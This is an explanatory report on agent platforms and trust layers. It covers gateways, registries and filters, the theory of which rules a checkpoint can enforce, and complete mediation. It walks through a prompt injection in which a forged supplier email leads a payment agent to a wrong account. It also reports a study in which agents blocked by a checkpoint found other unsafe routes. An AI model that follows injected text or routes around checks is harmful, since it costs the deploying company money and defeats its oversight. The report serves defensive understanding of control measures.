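# Agent platforms and trust layers: what third-party intermediaries can and cannot guarantee about AI agents

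## What agent platforms and trust layers do

An agent platform is a product from an outside company that stands between an AI agent and the people or systems the agent affects. Some platforms run the agent themselves, some carry the traffic between the agent and the systems it uses, and some mainly keep an inventory of a company's agents. Vendors market the safety functions of these products as a "trust layer" and promise that the software will record what agents do, enforce the permissions the buyer has set, and verify the agents' behaviour. How far vendors can keep these promises depends a good deal on where the product sits, because it can only record or stop what reaches it.

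The business is recent and already large. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of agents, since its launch in May. Each registration is an inventory entry for an agent, which could be an assistant that only answers questions about a document library or one that can move money. The figure is therefore a better measure of how many agents companies are trying to track than of how much authority they have given them. Kelly (2026) reported in *Trust and security top of mind* that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, made governance, observability and security a focus of its own agent strategy at its annual conference on 1 December.

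### Agents, tools and runtimes

A language model on its own produces text. If someone asks it to pay an invoice, it can list the steps, but the person has to carry them out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user in this case as the model's hands. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, choosing its actions step by step. A tool might search a mailbox, query a database or submit a payment.

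The model only produces text, but some of that text follows a fixed format that the surrounding software recognises as a request to do something outside the model. This request, known as a tool call, contains the name of a tool and its arguments, such as "make payment" with a payee, an account number and an amount.

The surrounding software is the runtime, which developers often call the harness. It gives the model its context (the company's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and the results so far), runs each tool call, and returns the result. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. The model doesn't access the bank directly, because an ordinary program does so at its request, and that program can record the request or refuse it. Every product in this market relies on this arrangement in some way.

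Most agents now reach their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company puts its mailbox or payment system behind an MCP server, a program that publishes a list of tools and accepts tool calls in a standard form. An MCP client inside the runtime sends the calls. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July 2026. (Automated systems download the same kit again and again, so this is not a count of agents.)

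MCP carries messages and leaves most of the oversight to whoever implements it. The specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and says a human should always be able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an implementation without such a human still conforms. The NSA found that many implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. It also found that once a user has approved an MCP server, the server can often gain new capabilities without further approval. Platform vendors sell products to address these gaps.

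They also sell protection against prompt injection, which is text in an agent's input that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, describes a phishing email that induces an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker can do this without a password by sending text that the agent will read.

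### One payment, step by step

A company might have an assistant that reads the accounts mailbox and pays suppliers. The same guidance describes a similar invented case, in which a procurement agent has broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers does not fit that description, so the company's assistant is a demanding test of what a platform can add.

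Suppose a clerk types: pay the invoice that came from our packaging supplier this morning. The request then travels as follows.

1. The runtime combines the clerk's words with the company's instructions and the list of tools, and sends everything to the model. A third party placed here can record the request, screen it, and refuse to pass it on.
2. The model returns a tool call that searches the mailbox. The runtime runs it, and the text of the supplier's email comes back. This is the point at which an outsider's words enter the process. A third party can scan them before the model receives them.
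3. The model returns a second tool call: pay 8,400 euros to a given account for a given invoice. For the first time the intended action exists in a definite form outside the model. The runtime can compare it with the company's rules, hold it until the clerk approves, or drop it.
4. The MCP client sends the call to a gateway, a platform component through which tool calls pass on their way to the tools. The gateway can log the call, check it and block it.
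5. The payment system's MCP server receives the call and presents the company's credential to the bank. Whoever issues that credential can withdraw it, and then the payment fails here.
6. The bank executes an ordinary payment instruction, subject to its own checks. From this moment a third party can still record the payment but can no longer prevent it. The confirmation travels back along the same path, and the model writes to the clerk that the supplier has its money.

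At step 4, the rules a gateway can enforce depend on which parts of a call it reads. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, a call sent over the web carries the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message, so that gateways can route and authorise calls without opening the body. The name may be enough for a weather lookup, but for a payment it shows only that the agent is asking to pay someone. The amount and the account number are in the arguments, so a gateway that enforces a 10,000-euro limit or a list of known accounts has to read those too.

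Suppose the email at step 2 was a forgery and led the model to use a different account number. The tool call at step 3 is still well-formed, names a tool the assistant may use, and has an amount that matches the invoice. It would pass a check that covers only whether the assistant may make payments, but comparing the account number with the supplier's file would stop it.

The final message to the clerk is the weakest record in the sequence. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design for controlling agents published on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, argues that evidence of enforcement cannot rest on the model's own account alone, since an attacker can influence that account through the same inputs that influence the actions. A gateway's log does not have this problem, but it shows only that the gateway forwarded a request to pay, which is less than buyers may assume. The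 bank's record is the only one that shows that money moved.

### Where the products sit

Vendors use overlapping names for their products, and a single product often combines several functions. Sorting them by position is more informative.

| Product | Position | What reaches it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service for building agents (Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft Foundry) | Around the agent; may supply runtime, gateway and logs | Up to the whole run, for agents that use its components | Any step at which the customer has switched on a check |
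| Registry or control plane (Microsoft Agent 365) | Beside the path, with connections to other platforms | Each agent's owner, origin and tools; its activity, where the other platform supplies it | Mainly the agent as a whole |
| Gateway | Between the runtime and the tools | The tool calls that pass through it, and their results | A single tool call |
| Identity provider (Microsoft Entra) | Where agents obtain credentials | Sign-ins and requests for access | Access to a system, but not each use of that access |
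| Content filter | At chosen points where text passes | The text that the runtime or gateway submits | A message or tool call that it scores as harmful |
| Library in the agent's own process | Inside the runtime | Whatever the developer's code hands to it | The calls that the code routes through it |

Cloud services can monitor agents more broadly than other intermediaries can, at least when the agents run on them. Microsoft says more than 80,000 companies use Foundry and can choose from over 11,000 models. AgentCore, the AWS counterpart, includes a gateway that can check every tool call against the customer's written policy before the tool receives it.

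Few large companies keep all their agents in one such service. The sales team may build in Salesforce, the data team in Databricks and the developers on AWS, each with its own console. To bring these agents together, the registry in Agent 365 copies them from each connected platform into one list without changing their code. On some platforms it also shows what an agent was asked, what it did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded. For an agent on another platform, the registry presumably holds only what that platform passes on, and an agent that nobody has registered or discovered does not appear. Microsoft also advertises rules that expire inactive agents, flag agents without an owner and block risky ones. Blocking the payment assistant would prevent its next payment but probably would not stop one already on its way to the bank.

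A gateway can stop that one payment, provided the call goes through it. Gateways also determine which tools the model can choose from. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven widely used gateways on 524 tasks, with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added to imitate a large company's clutter. Four of the gateways gave the model the full list of tools, and three made it search for tools. The full list worked better with the weaker of two OpenAI models (both since superseded), but search worked better with the stronger one once the list was long. Indirect attacks, in which the hostile text arrives through tools or data, succeeded substantially less often through the search-based gateways even with the stronger model, and almost all of that difference came from attacks planted in tools. Installing a gateway for control can therefore also improve or worsen how well the agent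 works and how well it resists being misled by outsiders. In May 2026, the NSA described security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing, and advised caution with sensitive data.

Amazon Bedrock Gateway, which AWS previewed in December 2026, sits between the customer and the models, whereas some other gateways sit between an agent and its tools. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), it lets a company set a dollar limit on what each user, group or role spends on models, and requests stop once the limit is reached. A 500-dollar limit would cap the cost of running the payment assistant, but not how much the assistant pays suppliers.

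A further control, at the network level below the gateway, can restrict which addresses the agent's traffic may reach. Silverlock points out that such a control can usually see a connection's destination but not the operation inside it, unless the protocol exposes the operation or a trusted component opens the traffic. In the example, it could confine the assistant to the company's own bank but typically could not tell a payment from a balance enquiry.

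Identity providers establish which agent is making a request. Microsoft says that every agent created in Foundry receives an identity at build time in Entra, its directory of users and accounts. The company is extending these identities to agents on platforms from Google, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Administrators can then tell agents apart from people and revoke an agent's access. However, an identity does not by itself limit what an agent can access. KBY Technologies points out, about the agent identities that AWS announced in the same week as Bedrock Gateway, that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity.

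Content filters use a model or classifier to judge from its meaning whether a text or an action breaks a rule. According to Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs*, Foundry's filters can run on the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. In the supplier payment example, these are the clerk's request, the payment call, the text of the email and the closing message. A filter may catch a manipulative email that no fixed rule describes, but because its judgment is an estimate, it may also miss one or block a harmless invoice.

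A library takes the least work to install. The developer adds it to the agent's code, where it can receive details that never leave the process, such as intermediate results. But it runs with the same privileges as the code it supervises, so a fault or compromise in that process can disable the check. It also misses any call that the developer forgot to route through it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promotes the gateway on the grounds that enforcement outside the agent's code stays reliable however the developer has built the agent. That holds for calls that go through the gateway, and AWS claims no more than that.

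### The parties, and who counts as a third one

Five parties have a stake in the payment. The model developer trained the model and shaped its general behaviour. The platform supplies the software in between. The customer is the organisation that deploys the agent, buys the platform and decides what the agent may do. The user is the clerk. And then there are outsiders whom the agent affects, here above all the supplier, who has no contract with the platform and normally no access to its logs, but who goes unpaid if the money ends up in the wrong account. (The attacker who forged the email is an outsider too, of a less sympathetic sort.)

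One company often fills several of these roles. Microsoft develops the Phi models, sells Foundry and Agent 365, and issues agents' identities through Entra. It is also a customer. *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how Microsoft restricts its less technical employees to agents that only retrieve information, while software engineers may use Foundry to build agents that take actions. Anthropic introduced MCP, develops the Claude models, and runs one of the agent-hosting services that Agent 365 connects to. AWS launched an open-weight AI model, whose parameters anyone can download, at the same conference as its new agent controls, as Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*.

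Whether a platform is a third party therefore depends on the deployment, not the product. If the payment assistant uses a Phi model in Foundry, with Foundry's filters, an Entra identity and an entry in Agent 365, Microsoft is keeping records on its own services, and the customer has no outside check on any of them. If the assistant instead runs a Claude model on AWS, the Agent 365 entry comes from a company that neither trained the model nor hosts the agent, although Microsoft still depends on AWS for the data. A buyer can find out which situation applies by listing which company operates the model, runtime, gateway, filter, identity service and log.

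## What a guarantee is, and which rules can be enforced in advance

A buyer cannot check a vendor's promise to "prevent unauthorised payments" because it does not specify which payments count as unauthorised, whether it covers payments that never touch the platform, or what the vendor owes the customer if an unauthorised payment gets through. A checkable guarantee has five parts: the property, the actions it covers, the assumptions behind it, the evidence for it, and what happens if it fails. For a daily cap on the payments assistant, these parts might read like this.

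| Part | What it has to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The rule, precisely enough to tell whether a given run broke it | No account receives more than 10,000 euros in one day |
| Actions covered | Which actions fall under the rule | The assistant's payment calls, but not payments that clerks enter at the bank |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the rule to hold | Every payment call passes through the gateway, the bank transfers the amount in the call, and the clock is right |
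| Evidence | Why anyone should believe it | The written policy, and a test in which the gateway refused payments just above the cap |
| Failure | What the software does, and what the vendor owes | The gateway stops all payments if it loses its running totals; the vendor reports any breach within a day and covers the excess |

*What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 paper by Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University, sets a similar minimum for reporting results on agent checkpoints, the components that allow or block an action before it takes effect. Ray asks for the policy language, the facts the checkpoint relies on without verifying, its target error rates, whether the agent can tell that something blocked it, and the data behind any statistical claim. The list does not cover what happens after a failure, which a buyer would also want to know.

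Even with all five parts filled in, the word "guarantee" can refer to four different things. The strongest is enforcement on every run. If the assumptions are true, no sequence of actions can break the rule, even one that an attacker has chosen. A statistical bound is weaker because it only limits how often violations get through on average, say to 5% of runs, and it depends on future violations resembling those in the vendor's test data. A record lets someone establish afterwards what happened, but it prevents nothing. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design with such a record, in which a single component accepts or declines every change that the agents propose and adds an entry to a permanent ledger each time. The entry for a refusal includes the rule that the change would have broken. A contractual promise changes who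 pays for a violation, and a vendor can make one without any technical control.

The forged invoice from the packaging supplier shows how these differ. If the platform enforces a rule that only accounts in the supplier file may receive money, the company keeps its 8,400 euros. Under a statistical bound, it probably keeps the money unless the forgery is unlike anything in the test data, which a competent forger would aim for. With a record, the company learns which account received the money, and with a contract it may get the money back from the vendor. Ray explicitly uses "certified" for both of the first two, so a buyer who reads that a product is certified still needs to ask which meaning applies.

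### Safety properties

Whether a checkpoint can enforce a rule on every run depends mostly on the form of the rule. The rules it can handle are safety properties. A safety property is a rule whose every violation shows at some definite point in a sequence of actions, after which nothing can repair it. "Never pay an account outside the supplier file" is an example, because the violation occurs with the first such payment and later good conduct does not undo it. (The term has little to do with whether a rule makes anyone safer. "Never send an email on a Tuesday" is a safety property too.)

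Let a run be an endless sequence of actions x = x₁x₂x₃…, and let a policy P be the set of runs that it accepts. P is a safety property if every run x outside P has a finite opening x₁…xₙ such that every run starting with that opening is also outside P. Such an opening is a bad history. All other finite histories are good, and Good(P) is the set of good histories. Real runs end, but adding steps that do nothing makes them endless, which gives "never" and "eventually" a clear meaning.

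Other rules, which theorists call liveness properties, require that something eventually happens, such as "every supplier gets paid". However long a supplier has waited, the money could still arrive tomorrow, so no finite history proves a violation. Ordinary business rules often combine safety and liveness properties. "Pay each invoice exactly once" forbids a second payment, which is a safety property, and requires a first, which is a liveness property. A checkpoint can enforce only the ban on a second payment.

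Adding a deadline to a rule, as in "pay within thirty days", makes it a safety property, because a violation is visible on day 31. A checkpoint still can't enforce the rule, for a reason that has been in the literature since 2000.

### From Schneider's monitors to edit automata

That year, Schneider asked in *Enforceable Security Policies* what a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and halts it before a forbidden step. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. Such a monitor must judge each run by itself, because it has no information about what the program might have done in other circumstances. It has no information about future steps either, so it must reject an unacceptable history even if later steps would have put things right. It must also make any rejection after finitely many steps. Schneider showed that any rule that fits these three constraints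 is a safety property, so these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

They can't enforce all of those. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may have to wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. The violation shows at a definite moment, but no monitor can stop the clock from reaching it. The thirty-day rule fails in the same way, because a gateway can block a payment but can't make one happen.

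Some rules can't be checked by looking at a single run. Suppose the company wants the assistant's emails to reveal nothing about how much cash the company has. Whether "we will pay you on Friday" reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written if the company had more money, and a record of the emails it did write doesn't show that. Schneider points out that a monitor said to prevent leaks actually enforces a stricter rule. His example is a ban on sending any message after the program has read a file. A monitor needs only two states to enforce this ban, "no file read yet" and "file read", but it will also block many harmless messages.

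The same paper also shows that two monitors in a row enforce both of their rules, so a company can write a complicated policy as a collection of simple ones and leave each to the component best placed to check it. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any laxer one, so a monitor that blocks everything enforces every safety property that tolerates inactivity. A vendor's claim that no violation got through is therefore little use to a buyer unless the vendor also reports how much legitimate work got through.

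*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, technical report 2003, journal article 2005) builds this second requirement into the definition of enforcement. Its monitors must be sound, so that their output always obeys the rule, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. Schneider's monitors can only halt a program, while these can also hold back an action or insert one.

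One of their examples is a market where every customer who takes apples must pay for them. A monitor that can only allow an action or halt the program has no safe choice when a customer takes three apples. If it allows this, payment may never come, and if it halts the program, it may block an honest purchase. An edit automaton holds the apples back until the payment arrives, then releases both together. It can enforce any rule on runs that end by withholding everything until the sequence so far is acceptable. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, by Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, extends the analysis to programs that may never stop. For these programs, edit automata can still enforce every reasonable safety property, some liveness properties, and some rules that are neither.

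A monitor loses these extra powers when it has to pass on each acceptable action before it receives the next one. For a program that may attempt its actions in any order, Ligatti and colleagues proved that every monitor under this constraint, whatever its editing powers, enforces exactly the safety properties. They note that the constraint usually applies to interactive programs, which need a result from one action before they can continue. An AI agent is usually such a program, because the model chooses each tool call based on earlier results. A gateway can hold an email in an outbox without much harm, but if it holds back a search of the mailbox, the assistant doesn't get the results it needs to continue.

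### What a checkpoint can enforce before an irreversible action

Ray adapts this theory to agents, whose actions often can't be undone and carry data such as names and amounts. At each step, the agent proposes an action. The checkpoint receives the history of actions that have already taken effect, the new proposal, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, which Ray writes as Π. These might be "Is this recipient on the approved list?" or "Does this text contain personal data?" For the theorem, Ray assumes the answers are always correct. The checkpoint then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another, and an action it has allowed is final.

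Ray's checkpoint has to be sound for every possible sequence of proposals. It also has to be strictly transparent, meaning that as long as the agent's proposals comply, it changes none of them at any step. The checkpoint is a simple machine with finitely many internal states, a fixed number of slots for remembering values, and counters, which can include a separate one for every recipient. T stands for the tests it may apply to these, and RA[T; Π] for all the policies whose good histories such a machine can recognise using the answers in Π.

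Ray's first theorem covers any policy P that accepts at least one run:

**A checkpoint of this kind can enforce P ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].**

Suppose a checkpoint must decide whether to allow an irreversible action before it happens, and must never interfere with compliant behaviour. It can enforce all the safety properties whose acceptable histories it can recognise, and no other properties.

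One direction of the proof constructs the checkpoint. The machine that recognises good histories runs alongside the agent, and the checkpoint blocks exactly those actions that would turn a good history into a bad one. A run can break a safety property only through a bad history, and the checkpoint prevents the agent from completing one, so the checkpoint is sound. A compliant run contains no bad history, so the checkpoint never interferes with it.

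Conversely, suppose that a checkpoint enforces P but P is not a safety property. Then there is an unacceptable run x whose actions up to any point are also the opening of some acceptable run, so the violation never shows. Let the agent propose the actions of x one by one. At each step, the checkpoint has exactly the information it would have in an acceptable run that begins with the same actions, including the one just proposed. Because the checkpoint is transparent, it must allow that action in the acceptable run, so it allows it in x too. It therefore allows the whole of x, which violates P, so it is not sound. P must therefore be a safety property. The good histories are also recognisable, because they are exactly the ones the checkpoint lets through unaltered.

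Ray shows that this limit also applies to more sophisticated checkpoints. For a checkpoint that can run any computable procedure, the condition is that P is a safety property and some program can decide which histories are good. The limit also remains if the checkpoint makes random choices or replaces bad actions with better ones. Human approval counts as such a replacement only if the human always picks an acceptable action, and Ray makes no claim about humans who sometimes don't. A checkpoint can enforce a rule such as "no payment above 5,000 euros without a clerk's approval", but it ensures only that the approval exists, and the clerk may have clicked without reading.

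In the theorem, soundness has to hold for every sequence of proposals, including those from an agent that an outsider has taken over through prompt injection. So as long as the answers in Π are right, the checkpoint doesn't depend on the model behaving well. This is the main reason to prefer a fixed rule, where one will do, to a judge (a model or classifier that scores whether an action breaks a rule).

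The theorem does not cover what happens after an action is blocked. The agent may retry, give up or look for another way to complete its task. None of these responses can break the rule, but they can affect whether the supplier gets paid. The proof also assumes that every relevant action reaches the checkpoint, a condition called complete mediation, which the next section examines.

### Three rules for the payments assistant

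Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules: it must not email personal data to anyone not on an approved list, it must not transfer more than a fixed amount to any recipient in a day, and it must not send anything after the user has revoked its access.

The revocation rule is the simplest. The checkpoint needs a single flag, which it sets when the revocation arrives, and then it blocks every attempt to send. This is the same two-state machine as the one for Schneider's ban on messages after reading a file, with "access revoked" in place of "file read". The first message after the revocation would break the rule, and the checkpoint can recognise that message with certainty. However, the guarantee starts only when the revocation reaches the checkpoint, which may be a little after the clerk presses the button. The checkpoint cannot take back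 a payment that went to the bank in between.

For the daily cap the checkpoint keeps a running total for each pair of recipient and day. If k is the recipient, w the day, v the amount of the new payment and c the cap, the test is

spent(k, w) + v ≤ c.

With a daily cap of 10,000 euros per supplier, the packaging supplier's invoice for 8,400 passes. A second invoice for 2,000 would bring the day's total to 10,400, so the checkpoint blocks it, while one for 1,600 would reach the cap exactly and pass. The supplier's total starts again from zero the next day. These checks are arithmetic on numbers in the tool call, except for the date, which has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence.

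The cap works only if all payments count toward one total. Sterling gives an example of two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars, where one can spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. Each stays within the budget according to the information it has, but together they spend 105,000. The assistant's cap would fail in the same way if two gateways kept separate totals, and a company that runs agents on several platforms may well have two gateways. The cap also limits only what any one account receives in a day, so the forged invoice for 8,400 euros passes, and the company's losses across all accounts are not limited. To limit those, the company needs a second cap on the total paid to all accounts, which is just as easy to enforce.

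The rule about personal data is also a safety property, since a violation can be seen at the moment the email leaves. The platform can check exactly whether the recipient's address is on the approved list, but it needs a judge to decide whether the text contains personal data. A pattern can find a bank account number but won't find "your usual contact is recovering from her operation, so please write to me instead", which discloses something about a person's health without a name or a number. The share of violations that a judge lets through is its miss rate, and the share of acceptable actions that it stops is its false-block rate.

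Ray's theorem still applies, but to a different rule. With a judge in place, the checkpoint enforces "no email *that the judge flags* goes to anyone off the list", exactly and on every run, but the company wanted a rule about emails that contain personal data. The two rules differ whenever the judge misclassifies an email, and a more rigorous checkpoint cannot reduce those errors. How small the error rates can get is a statistical question that Ray takes up separately, and it belongs with the evidence on detection.

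The customer can avoid the judge by choosing a stricter rule, as Schneider's analysis suggests. "No email at all to anyone off the approved list" can be enforced exactly, and obeying it guarantees that the original rule is obeyed too. The assistant then can't answer a first enquiry from a new supplier, however innocent, but that may well be acceptable if it deals with forty regular suppliers.

A fourth rule is that every payment is eventually confirmed by a message from the supplier that the money has arrived. When the assistant proposes its first payment, the checkpoint can block it or allow it. If it blocks the payment, it may have disturbed a compliant run in which the confirmation would have come an hour later. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, which would break the rule, and the money can't be recalled. The checkpoint can't tell which run it is in, because the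 two are identical up to that point. An edit automaton would hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived, but the supplier can't confirm receipt of money that hasn't been sent.

Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

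The customer can often replace such a rule with a similar safety property. If the confirmation comes from a second clerk at the company, the company can require it before the payment. If it has to come from the supplier, the rule could be "no new payment to a supplier whose last payment is unconfirmed". A checkpoint can enforce that with one flag per supplier, and it limits the damage to a single payment per supplier. These rules differ from the original, and whether they are good substitutes is a business question. A vendor who offers "guaranteed confirmation" is probably selling one of them.

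### Checking a policy before it runs

If a rule never blocks anything, the agent may be behaving well, or somebody may have mistyped the rule. The log looks the same in both cases, so a customer would like a tool that checks before deployment whether a policy could ever forbid anything. Ray shows that no such tool can exist for some policy languages.

The problem arises when a language has two counters that can go down as well as up, and can test whether each is zero. Such a language can imitate any computer program, although very slowly, using a construction called a two-counter Minsky machine. Ray takes an arbitrary machine of this kind and writes a policy that carries out one of its instructions each time the agent acts, and that forbids the action at which the machine would halt. The policy therefore forbids something if and only if the machine eventually halts. No program can determine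 in all cases whether such a machine halts, so no program can determine in all cases whether a policy will ever forbid something.

Such policies are still not hard to enforce, because at each step the checkpoint carries out one instruction and checks whether the action is forbidden. The result excludes a tool that works for every policy in the language, but a person or a program can often settle a given case.

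Ray also describes a restricted language for which the tool does exist. Its counters only go up. Each test compares one counter, or that counter plus the current action's amount, with a fixed number. If the policy keeps a counter for each recipient, an action that names one recipient can't change the other recipients' counters.

Two simplifications then make the analysis possible. First, if the highest number in a policy is 10,000, a total of 10,001 and a total of 5 million are equivalent, because neither can come back under the cap. The tool can treat everything above 10,000 as one value, which leaves finitely many cases. Second, the recipients are independent of each other, so if one recipient considered alone cannot exceed the cap, none can. The tool therefore needs to follow only one recipient, although the live system may have thousands. The problem is in the class PSPACE, which means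 that the memory needed to solve it grows moderately with the size of the policy, though the time needed may still grow exponentially in the worst case.

The restricted language covers much of what companies want from a gateway: daily caps, limits on the number of calls, a requirement to log in before access, and a ban on sending after revocation. Daily caps fit because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to go down. Some natural rules fall outside the language. A cap that lets refunds reduce the running total needs a counter that can go down, and "never pay out more than the company has received in approved invoices" needs a comparison between two running totals. Ray's positive result doesn't cover either rule, though this alone doesn't show that they are impossible to analyse.

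A more expressive policy language lets the customer state more rules, but past a certain point no automatic check can always work. Even the check that Ray proves possible can't detect that someone typed 100,000 where they meant 10,000, though it can show that the company's cap could block some payment.

### Breaking a broad goal into rules

These rules are rather narrow, while customers want an agent that acts in their interest. One could argue that the gap is easy to close, because acting in the customer's interest can be broken down into enforceable rules. A finance department, for example, doesn't rely on its staff's general devotion to the company. It has spending limits, approved suppliers, a second signature above a certain amount, and a requirement that each payment match an order. Each of these is a safety property, and since monitors can be combined, a checkpoint can enforce all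 of them together.

This works well for the worst outcomes but less well for the rest. A checkpoint that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier file, up to a cap, and against a matching order would have stopped the forged invoice without any model having to work out the company's interests.

Part of the goal is that the agent does certain things. It is in the customer's interest that the assistant pays on time, answers suppliers and claims discounts before they expire, but a checkpoint can't make any of these happen. Another part depends on what the agent could have done instead. A payment of 8,400 euros may satisfy every rule and still be a bad deal if another supplier offered the same boxes for 6,000, and the sequence of actions may contain no trace of that offer. A third part depends on judgements of meaning, such as whether an email is misleading, and for these the checkpoint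 must again rely on a judge.

The translation can also go wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck of the field. On one benchmark, where language models translated ordinary English into a formal planning language, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. These figures are a reason to review any policy that a model translates from a company's handbook, but they are weak evidence of how often a careful person gets a spending rule wrong, since they measure machine translation into a planning language.

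People make such errors too. Schneider observes that a ban on sending messages after reading files is only as good as its definition of "send", since a system may offer many ways to do so, some of them deeply buried. If the definition omits one, messages can still get out while the monitor enforces the rule as written. Sterling proves that a certain design always preserves its rules, but says the proof does not cover poorly specified rules. The system will enforce such a rule faithfully and still misbehave in the real world.

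An agent may do a task badly even when the rules for each action are correct. In a review, Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which a checkpoint blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is one study, and Dantas and colleagues say the finding needs replication. The checkpoint was also imperfect, so the result doesn't contradict Ray's theorem. But it suggests that a vendor's figure for blocked actions is a poor guide to how many invoices the assistant will pay properly.

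When it is unclear whether an action would violate a safety property, a checkpoint can always safely block it, because blocking an action never turns a good history into a bad one. The broad goal, "act in the customer's interest", has no such safe default. Blocking payment of a genuine invoice on the day it is due breaks none of the rules beneath that goal, but the company then owes a late fee.

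## Whether every action passes through the checkpoint

A checkpoint can't stop an action that never reaches it. Ray's theorem and the sample guarantee for the daily cap both assume that every relevant action passes through the checkpoint. The customer has to ensure this, and the vendor often can't tell whether it is true.

### The reference monitor

The problem predates AI agents by decades. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that one of them might write a program that took control of the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building shared systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list works like a table with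 a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. On an agent platform, the checkpoint corresponds to the monitor, the agent to the suspect user, and the tools to the files and devices.

The monitor must always be invoked. Anderson argued that any program exempt from its checks becomes part of the security apparatus, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. His example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this check for most of the time that the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the monitor, and with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.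 Similarly, if a runtime can reach the bank without going through the gateway, the customer relies on the whole runtime, including every library in it, as much as on the gateway.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. The principle also covers startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when people tend to switch checks off. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that rely on an earlier approval instead of checking again, because the authority may have changed since. In a modern case, the NSA found that an approved MCP server can often gain new capabilities without further approval.

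Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why the mechanism should be small. A mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because normal users don't try such paths. A year of trouble-free payments through the gateway is therefore weak evidence that no other route to the bank exists.

Security engineers use "trusted computing base" to mean all the hardware and software in which a fault could break a rule. "Trusted" means that the customer has to rely on these components, whether or not they deserve it. For the assistant's daily cap, the base includes the gateway, its running totals, the clock, the service that identifies the calling agent, and the machines on which these run. The model should be outside it, since the cap is supposed to hold even when a forged invoice misleads the model. If someone gives the agent its own key to the bank, the model and the runtime become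 part of the trusted computing base.

Anderson's panel thought there was little chance of securing a system by adding protection afterwards, and most agent platforms are additions of this kind. But the panel considered a secure query system feasible on existing machines if its users could only submit queries and trustworthy people built and maintained it. An assistant that can only search a mailbox and request payments is similarly restricted. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the case the panel considered unsolved.

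### What "can't circumvent" depends on

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes the company's gateway, with a policy attached, as "a single checkpoint the LLM can't circumvent", because the model can act only through the runtime. That premise is correct, but the runtime may be able to act without the gateway. The same article limits enforcement to "all tool traffic routed through the Gateway" and places the gateway between the agent and its *remote* tools. A tool that runs inside the runtime, such as one that executes code, may not be behind the gateway.

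To get from "the model has to go through the runtime" to "no forbidden payment takes place", the argument needs four premises.

| Premise | How it could fail | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Every route from the agent to the bank passes through the gateway | The runtime has another tool or connection that reaches the bank | The customer, together with the cloud provider if that company hosts the agent |
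| The agent holds no other credential that the bank accepts | A payment key from an earlier task is still in the agent's environment | The customer, and whoever issues credentials |
| The policy forbids what the customer wants to forbid | Someone typed the wrong cap | The customer, though the vendor can supply tools that find some errors |
| The gateway applies the policy correctly and the agent can't alter it | The gateway has a software flaw, or an intruder controls it | Mainly the vendor |

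AWS can vouch for the gateway's soundness, but the other three premises depend largely on the customer. So "can't circumvent" may accurately describe a well-configured deployment, but the product alone doesn't ensure it.

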